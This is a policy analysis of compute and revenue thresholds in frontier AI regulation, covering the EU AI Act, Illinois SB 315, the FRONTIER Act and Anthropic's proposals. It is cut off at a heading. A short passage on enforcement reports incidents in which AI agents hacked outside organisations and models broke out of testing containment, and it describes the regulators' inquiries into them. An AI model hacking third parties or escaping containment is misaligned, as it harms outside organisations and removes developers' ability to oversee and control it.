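When negotiators chose the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it was just below the compute used to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of that year, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. By then, a developer could train a model with one-fortieth of Grok-3's compute and still have systemic-risk duties.

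Training compute has grown because spending on chips for the largest training run has roughly tripled every year, each dollar buys more computation, and training runs last longer, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Together, these trends multiply the compute of the largest run by about 4.6 a year. The supply of chips was still growing quickly in late 2026. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

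Smaller developers cross a fixed threshold later than the leaders, but they do cross it if they keep pace. Suppose one developer always uses a tenth of the leader's compute and another uses a hundredth. At 4.6-fold growth, compute rises tenfold in about a year and a half:

log 10 ÷ log 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years

The first developer crosses 10^25 about eighteen months after the leader, and the second about three years after. Far more models are well behind the frontier than close to it, so the number of new models above the threshold rises every year.

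### The count and the forecasts

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It thinks another 22 are probably below the threshold but cannot rule out that they reach it. The 33 models come from 12 developers, which may be why some secondary reports give a count of 12. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models, and Mistral, with two, is the only European developer.

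The list's newest entries date from mid-2025, even in the copy online in November 2026, so the true number must be higher. Many of the estimates are also rough. Where developers published too little information, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate.

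Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest how quickly the number of models above the threshold could grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's total AI compute, estimated how much of it developers would use to train models for release, and divided that amount among models of different sizes following past patterns. Epoch AI instead projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models each year.

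| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median number of models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | Over 200 | About 60 to 500 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, which misses many smaller ones.

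Neither forecast directly predicts how many models will have systemic-risk duties in the EU. Kumar and Manning point out that some developers will release their models only outside the EU, for example in China, and that the Act may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. But companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

Companies' compliance work will also grow more slowly than the number of models. The EU's code of practice, which developers can use voluntarily to show compliance, reduces the work on a model that is no more dangerous than one its developer has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases three models of different sizes together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar protections, it has little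 extra to do for them. The number of companies may therefore be a better guide to the burden than the number of models. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies at 5 to 15 worldwide.

### The rethink after DeepSeek

Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported in spring 2025 that DeepSeek's success that January had prompted the Commission to discuss the threshold. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm that developers had probably trained "large numbers of models" above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that others could reach the frontier with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time, and that benchmarks and other measures of capability should supplement it.

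Regnier's first observation supports raising the threshold, and his second supports lowering it. The Commission would have had to cut the threshold by about two-thirds to cover DeepSeek-V3 automatically.

Pinsent Masons thought raising the threshold would suit the political mood. In 2024, Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had cited the Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models as an example of regulation that held back innovation. US Vice President JD Vance had also attacked the EU's approach, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape. The firm added that the Commission could still designate a model like DeepSeek's individually, whatever the threshold.

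### French and German pressure

By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They had opposed any binding rules for these models in 2023 for the same reason. France's interest is clear, because Epoch AI's list includes Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2. No German developer is on the list, so Germany had more to gain for future models than for existing ones.

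Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported an update. Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, had co-chaired the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter. His backing shows that support for a revision extended beyond governments protecting their own companies, but he did not necessarily want the increase that France and Germany wanted. Bertuzzi reports that these experts also favoured adding a way for developers to rebut their classification. The Act already had one, which the Commission had explained in guidelines twelve days before Bertuzzi's report, so the experts may have wanted an easier or broader procedure.

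The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. It is unclear what the Commission told them. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify digital law.

On 10 October, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on general-purpose models, which covered, among other subjects, possible measures of systemic risk, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025).

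By February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that gave top priority to procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, and it was unclear whether the Commission would act on them in 2026. If the Commission kept to this order, it would reconsider the compute threshold before deciding how to measure capability, even though Regnier had said the law needed both.

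In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A developer that had spent months preparing for systemic-risk duties might find it no longer had them. New capability criteria could instead impose those duties on a developer that had planned its model to stay below 10^25.

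### What the 2026 amendments left alone

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a simplification law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. France and Germany supported the Commission in easing AI and data rules, as Armangau and Genovese (2025) reported in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. Germany had already sent Brussels more than ten pages of requested changes that autumn, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

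The resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) is dated 8 July. Among other things, it softened a duty to train staff in the use of AI and banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

The omnibus did not amend Article 51, and the threshold is still 10^25. In its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the European Commission labels the passages that the omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no such label.

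In February, 21 member states sent written comments on a draft of the omnibus. None of the general comments in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) mentions the compute threshold. They mostly concern deadlines and the proposed ban on intimate images. Germany referred to its October position paper and January comments, and France made no general comment.

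The two governments may still have wanted a higher threshold, since they could ask the Commission to raise it through a delegated act instead of the omnibus.

### Raising the threshold to 10^26

A threshold of 10^26 would match the compute figure in California and New York, although the EU would still count compute by its own rules. It would also remove nearly every model on Epoch AI's list from the stricter tier. The table shows the effect on the 25 models with numerical estimates. The middle figure, 3 × 10^25, is only an illustration of a smaller increase.

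| Threshold | Models above it | Their developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23, with two more exactly at the threshold | Eleven companies, including Mistral |
| 3 × 10^25 | 11 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu |
| 10^26 | 2 | xAI and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic |

Of the models with compute estimates, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above a threshold of 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, would fall below it, as would Llama 3.1 405B and both Mistral models. Some of the eight models without estimates, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, might remain above it.

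A smaller increase, to 3 × 10^25, would be enough to exclude these two Mistral models, since Epoch AI puts Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. It would also exclude GPT-4, which has the same estimate and was the model that the 2023 threshold most clearly covered.

The largest American companies might benefit only briefly, because their newer models would soon pass the higher threshold if they had not already. Developers further behind would benefit for longer. Those with open-source models would no longer have to meet the systemic-risk duties and could again use the exemption from some of the basic duties.

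Raising the threshold tenfold would also undo less than two years of growth in the number of models above it. In April 2025 about 30 public models were above 10^25, according to Kumar and Manning. Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 will be above 10^26 by the start of 2027. In exchange for that delay, regulators would miss more models that reach high capability with less compute.

A threshold that moved with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier. If the stricter tier covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, Kumar and Manning expect it would gain a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models would still be covered. But developers would need to know the size of a competitor's largest run, and many companies keep that secret.

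### Adding capability criteria

Article 51 also lets the Commission supplement benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticised the Act's "unidimensional" thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technology. Using capability criteria would address part of that criticism.

Their effect would depend on how the Commission combined them with compute. If a model had to meet both the compute and results criteria, older or inefficient models such as Inflection-2 would probably leave the category. If meeting either criterion were enough, no model would leave, and an efficient model like DeepSeek's could enter without an individual designation.

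A joint test would suit France and Germany better, while an alternative test would address the problem DeepSeek exposed. With either test, the Commission could preserve early notice by using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggested, and then basing a model's duties on its capability results.

### Keeping 10^25 and relying on rebuttals

If the Commission kept the threshold, no developer would automatically leave the systemic-risk category, but those with weaker models could ask to. Mistral, for example, could argue for removing Mistral Large 2, which used about 22 times less compute than Grok-3. Leading developers would be unlikely to succeed with their newest models.

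The Commission loses the least information under this option, since every developer above 10^25 still has to notify it. The option also avoids exempting a dangerous model merely because it used less compute than its competitors. But it creates work for developers and for the AI Office, which would have to judge far more cases if the number of models approached 165.

A modest increase combined with an easier rebuttal procedure would reduce that work, and comes closest to what Bengio and the other experts reportedly supported. It would still miss efficient models below the threshold unless the Commission designated them.

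### The first enforcement steps

The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's account and 29 August according to Mondaq. Only one of the two sets of requests concerned safety.

In the safety requests, the AI Office asked about security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. It did not name the recipients, but Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

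The other requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Copyright and training-data duties apply to general-purpose models both above and below the 10^25 threshold, so the number of recipients does not indicate how many companies are in the stricter tier.

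If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model and require changes. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.

By October the Commission was also looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Changing the compute threshold would not settle that question, because it concerns when a developer's duties begin rather than how large its model is.

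A panel of independent scientists has helped the Commission since June. The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and later contributed questions for the AI Office to send the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

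At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention the compute threshold.

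## Illinois and Congress, 2026

By spring 2026, California and New York both reserved their heaviest duties for developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Illinois adopted that rule in July and added a yearly independent audit. In Congress, the $500 million figure lasted only a few weeks. Two House texts and a proposal from Anthropic each defined the covered developers differently, and all three came with plans to override some state laws.

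### A heavier duty at the same threshold

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law uses the same two thresholds as California and New York, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The law counts later fine-tuning towards the compute threshold and affiliates' revenue towards the revenue threshold.

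Legislators probably added the revenue figure to SB 315 by amendment. It was almost certainly not in the first version, because BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* dates the bill's introduction to 24 January 2025, seven months before $500 million appeared in California's bill. A likely source is the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, a separate bill with the same title, which BillTrack50 summarises as already using the $500 million test. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the day after SB 315 crossed to the House, and the legislature passed SB 315 a week later. It is unclear whether legislators tried any other figure in SB 315.

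SB 3312's synopsis does not mention audits, but the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a House bill on frontier models and chatbots, does, so more than one Illinois legislator was interested in them.

Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly used a threshold for the opposite purpose, to determine which developers could be protected from liability. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or one with a compute cost above $100 million. The developer of such a model would not have been liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had, among other things, published a safety protocol. Because a model had to meet only one of the two tests, the bill would have helped more companies than if it had required both.

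SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require large frontier developers to have a safety framework or an audit until 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will enforce the law, and private individuals cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

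The audit requirement makes crossing the revenue threshold more consequential. A frontier developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million must write a safety framework in all three states, and in Illinois it must also hire an outside auditor every year. Its audit duty is the same as that of a company with a hundred times its revenue. Because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, 2027 revenue will determine who needs an audit when the duty begins.

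In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Edly-Allen argued for putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Advocates of regulation called the bill only a first step. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* described the $500 million threshold as "tailored to capture only the largest entities". OpenAI, one of those entities, suggested a requirement similar to the Illinois one when it objected to a Massachusetts AI safety bill that Anthropic supported, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

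### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

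The draft kept the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes large frontier developers as those with ">$500M in revenue", which also matches the states' threshold. But the sponsors added a condition that no state had. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all.

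That floor would have exempted a start-up with $30 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would also have exempted a laboratory that spent $1.2 billion a year on research and sold nothing. Both have basic duties under the three state laws, such as reporting critical safety incidents.

For companies above $500 million, the draft was stricter than Illinois' law. They would have had to use a federally licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. SB 315 requires outside audits but has no licensing system for the auditors.

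### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as part of the same framework as the June draft, but the bill's thresholds are quite different. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), numbered H.R. 9925, defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and again sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. It drops the $50 million floor for basic duties and the $500 million test.

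Over the preceding 36 months, a large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, and spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Average per year over the 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
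|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $17 million in revenue and at least $333 million in AI spending | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $1.67 billion in revenue and at least $3.33 billion in AI spending | Licensed verification organisation assesses at least every six months whether safeguards are adequate |

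The sponsors split the two jobs that the June draft had given to one auditor. Under that draft, a company that earns $800 million and spends $1.5 billion on AI each year would have had a licensed organisation judge the quality of its safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, its three-year totals of $2.4 billion in revenue and $4.5 billion in AI spending would put it in the middle tier, where an auditor checks only whether a company follows the framework it wrote.

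Because the spending figure is part of a joint test, it can also take companies out of the middle tier. A developer that earns $600 million and spends $250 million on AI each year is a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have only the basic duties, because its three-year spending is $750 million. The laboratory with no revenue also stays in the lowest tier, despite spending $3.6 billion.

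Modest revenue would change that. Suppose the laboratory starts selling access to its model in January 2027 and earns $10 million a month. Its revenue passes $50 million in June, and it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 July, because the bill applies its test on the first day of every month. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, or until a year after enactment if that came later. Even in 2028, the state laws would not treat it as large, because its 2027 revenue of $120 million is far below their $500 million threshold.

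The bill also counts amounts "paid or incurred" on AI development regardless of how a company books them, so companies could not lower their total by spreading the cost of chips over several years. Developers would still have to decide how much of a data centre's cost to attribute to development when the same chips also serve customers.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. California counts companies linked by control "directly or indirectly", while the FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the Act would count a parent's revenue if it owns the developer through a holding company, but not if it owns the developer outright. A corporate group could then lower its developer's counted revenue by simplifying its structure, which the sponsors are unlikely to have intended.

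Under the bill, any frontier developer, large or small, could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, whereas California fines only large developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of any frontier model, whatever its developer's size, if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could "increase" the compute, revenue and spending figures but not lower them, and would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware when setting them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do so.

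### Anthropic's spending alternative

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes rules for developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and that have either "more than $500 million" in yearly revenue from AI or over $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. The company suggested that legislators might later add a threshold based on capabilities, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

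The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the American one, so the company-size test is the main limit on which companies are covered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the thresholds would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

| Text | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
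| SB 315, basic duties | More than 10^26 | No minimum |
| SB 315, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Great American AI Act draft, basic duties | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue |
| Great American AI Act draft, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | More than 10^26 | No minimum |
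| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |

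Anthropic's test is the only one in the table that imposes the full set of duties on the laboratory without sales. The laboratory qualifies under the spending alternative because it spends $1.2 billion a year on research. The same alternative would also cover a corporation that builds a frontier model only for its own use, and a new company whose revenue has not yet caught up with its spending.

The alternative also has gaps. A developer with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending meets neither condition, and DeepSeek-V3 falls below even Anthropic's compute figure. The test also counts only revenue from AI, so a retailer that owns a small frontier developer could be covered by the state laws but not by this test.

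In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave as example cutoffs about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. A California Assembly committee took the $100 million figure from this proposal for the state's revenue threshold but left out the spending figure. New York and Illinois then followed California, so none of the three states has a spending alternative.

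Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report of 16 October that company representatives had shown the bill to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the $500 million and $1 billion figures to the framework. The bill therefore probably uses them too, but neither account quotes its definition of a covered developer.

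### Preemption and the developers left out

Many AI companies and the Trump administration wanted a federal law to preempt state AI laws. Congress had already refused to do this without conditions. In July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The 2026 proposals combined narrower preemption with federal duties, as a concession to safety advocates.

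Each federal text would remove more developers from state law than it would bring under federal law, so some companies below the federal thresholds would be covered by neither. The table shows what four hypothetical developers would have to do if a federal text replaced the state laws. It assumes that each developer's revenue and spending have stayed constant for three years, and that Anthropic's bill uses the framework's thresholds and overrides the state duties.

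| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $30 million in revenue, $100 million in AI spending | Basic duties | None | Basic duties | None |
| Laboratory: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $1.2 billion in AI spending | Basic duties | None | Basic duties | All duties |
| Profitable developer: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $600 million in AI revenue, $250 million in AI spending | Main duties, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Main duties, with audits | Basic duties | All duties |
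| Efficient developer: 4 × 10^24 FLOP, $50 million in revenue, $200 million in AI spending | None | None | None | None |

The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The start-up and the laboratory would have gone from basic duties to none. The ban would have lasted three years, after which states could have applied their laws again. The draft preserved general laws, common-law remedies and rules on how people use AI, so a person harmed by the start-up's model could still have sued. The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over where development ends and use begins, since many state laws regulate both.

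The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower in subject but has no end date. It covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reports of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. State whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside these three areas.

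The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers the same subjects as its duties, but more companies. The duties apply to developers above 10^26 operations, while the clause applies to any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, except one that only deploys it. The efficient developer in the table has no duties under any of the texts. A state could now cover that developer by lowering its own threshold. The Act would prevent this, and the Under Secretary could not lower the federal threshold either. If a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to require its developer to report incidents.

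The Under Secretary could widen this gap by raising the thresholds. If the compute threshold rose to 10^27, the first three developers in the table would lose their remaining federal duties, and the states could not restore them. The bill limits this power by requiring the thresholds to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. It also bars states from enforcing only those laws that impose "new" obligations. A state might argue that a duty already in force is not new, though the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise.

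The profitable developer is due to have yearly audits in Illinois from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would preempt that requirement and leave the developer with no audit duty.

Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws in the same three areas, according to Baker Botts. If the bill uses the framework's thresholds, it has no lower tier for smaller frontier developers, so the start-up would lose its basic duties. The laboratory would gain duties that no state imposes on it.

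One argument for preempting state law even for companies without federal duties is that a federal exemption would do little for a start-up if dozens of states could still regulate it. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported both House texts, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But the existing state laws differed little in which companies they covered. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws similar enough to have created a de facto national standard.

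### Sponsors, critics and the Senate

Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. He and Trahan had presented the June draft as a starting point for discussion, and it drew objections from both parties. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy called it inadequate. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some in industry also opposed the draft, and many observers did not expect it to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes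 Federal AI Governance Framework*.

These objections mostly concerned preemption and the strength of the duties. Roy rejected preemption outright, so changing the revenue threshold would not have satisfied him.

In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to preempt state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. By October it was circulating its own draft of such a law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary order the halt directly.

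Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating their own AI safety bill, according to a Semafor report of 10 September cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). It is unclear which developers they intended the bill to cover or whether it would preempt state law.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. Congress then left Washington until after the November midterm elections. On 5 November, two days after the elections, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

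## Which developers each version covered

Real companies are harder to classify than hypothetical ones because most leading developers do not publish how much compute they use. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had probably passed every threshold, so the choice between versions made little difference for them. It mattered more for xAI, Mistral and any well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

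### Compute at the time of each law

The best public estimates of training compute for most developers come from Epoch AI and stop in mid-2025, shortly before California enacted SB 53. The table gives each company's largest estimate when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and in mid-2025. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from the parameter and token counts that DeepSeek published.

| Developer | September 2024 | Mid-2025 | Quality of the later figure |
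|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 (GPT-4o) | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Low precision; no figure for o3 |
| Anthropic | 3.6 × 10^25 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Speculative |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | No figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) | High precision, but the model was still in training |
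| xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 (Grok-2) | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | High precision |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | The same | Low precision |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V2) | 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | Published inputs |

On these figures, SB 1047 would have covered none of the seven companies on the day of the veto, with or without its $100 million cost test. Google came closest, at half the compute threshold.

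A year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, only xAI had clearly passed 10^26 operations. Anthropic probably had, but Epoch AI's reasoning about Claude Opus 4 is consistent with anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would have crossed the threshold if it used 1.6 times the estimated compute, and an error of that size would not be unusual. A company also becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts a large enough training run, and outsiders rarely know when that happens.

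Unlike SB 53, SB 1047's final text and New York's June 2025 text included a cost test that could have exempted Anthropic in mid-2025 even if Claude Opus 4 had passed 10^26 operations. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, $70 million for 10^26 operations, the model would have cost about $105 million, or between $35 million and $140 million across Epoch AI's range.

The evidence about the largest developers in late 2026 is only indirect. If OpenAI's biggest run grew at the general rate of about 4.6-fold a year, it passed 10^26 operations within four months of GPT-4.5. Mistral's account of its rivals also suggests runs above 10^26. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* quotes the company as saying that its largest competitors have several hundred thousand to a million chips. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 200,000 chips would perform 10^26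 operations in about two weeks. Mistral has an interest in making its own cluster look small, but even 20,000 chips would need only five months.

### Where revenue matters

A revenue test matters only for companies above the compute threshold, which Mistral's and DeepSeek's known models do not reach. It would not exempt the largest developers, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta each earn more than $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic were earning billions by 2025. Revenue could decide coverage only for xAI and for laboratories that sell little or nothing.

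The next table applies each text to the evidence for late 2026, as if all of them were in force. "Covered" means the full set of duties, which in the EU is the systemic-risk tier. The last four rows are hypothetical:

- a laboratory with no sales that has trained a 2 × 10^26 model for $150 million;
- the same laboratory before it starts training a model;
- a university that has released a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 operations;
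- a firm that has fine-tuned Mistral Large 4 on 200 billion tokens.

| Developer | EU, 10^25 | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047 with cost test | SB 53, $100 million revenue | SB 53 as signed, $500 million | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
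| xAI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered, with affiliates | Covered | Covered, with affiliates |
| Mistral | Probably covered | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek, on V3's figures | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with a large model | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Lighter duties | Covered | Lighter duties |
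| Laboratory without a model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| University | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fine-tuning firm | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

DeepSeek's row might look different for its newer models. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net that most Chinese laboratories use two to three times as many chips as Mistral's 4,000. If DeepSeek had 10,000 chips as fast as Meta's, it could cross the EU threshold in about a month but would need more than nine months to reach 10^26. Lample was not talking about DeepSeek specifically, so his estimate is weak evidence of its actual compute.

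### Mistral Large 4 and the missing token count

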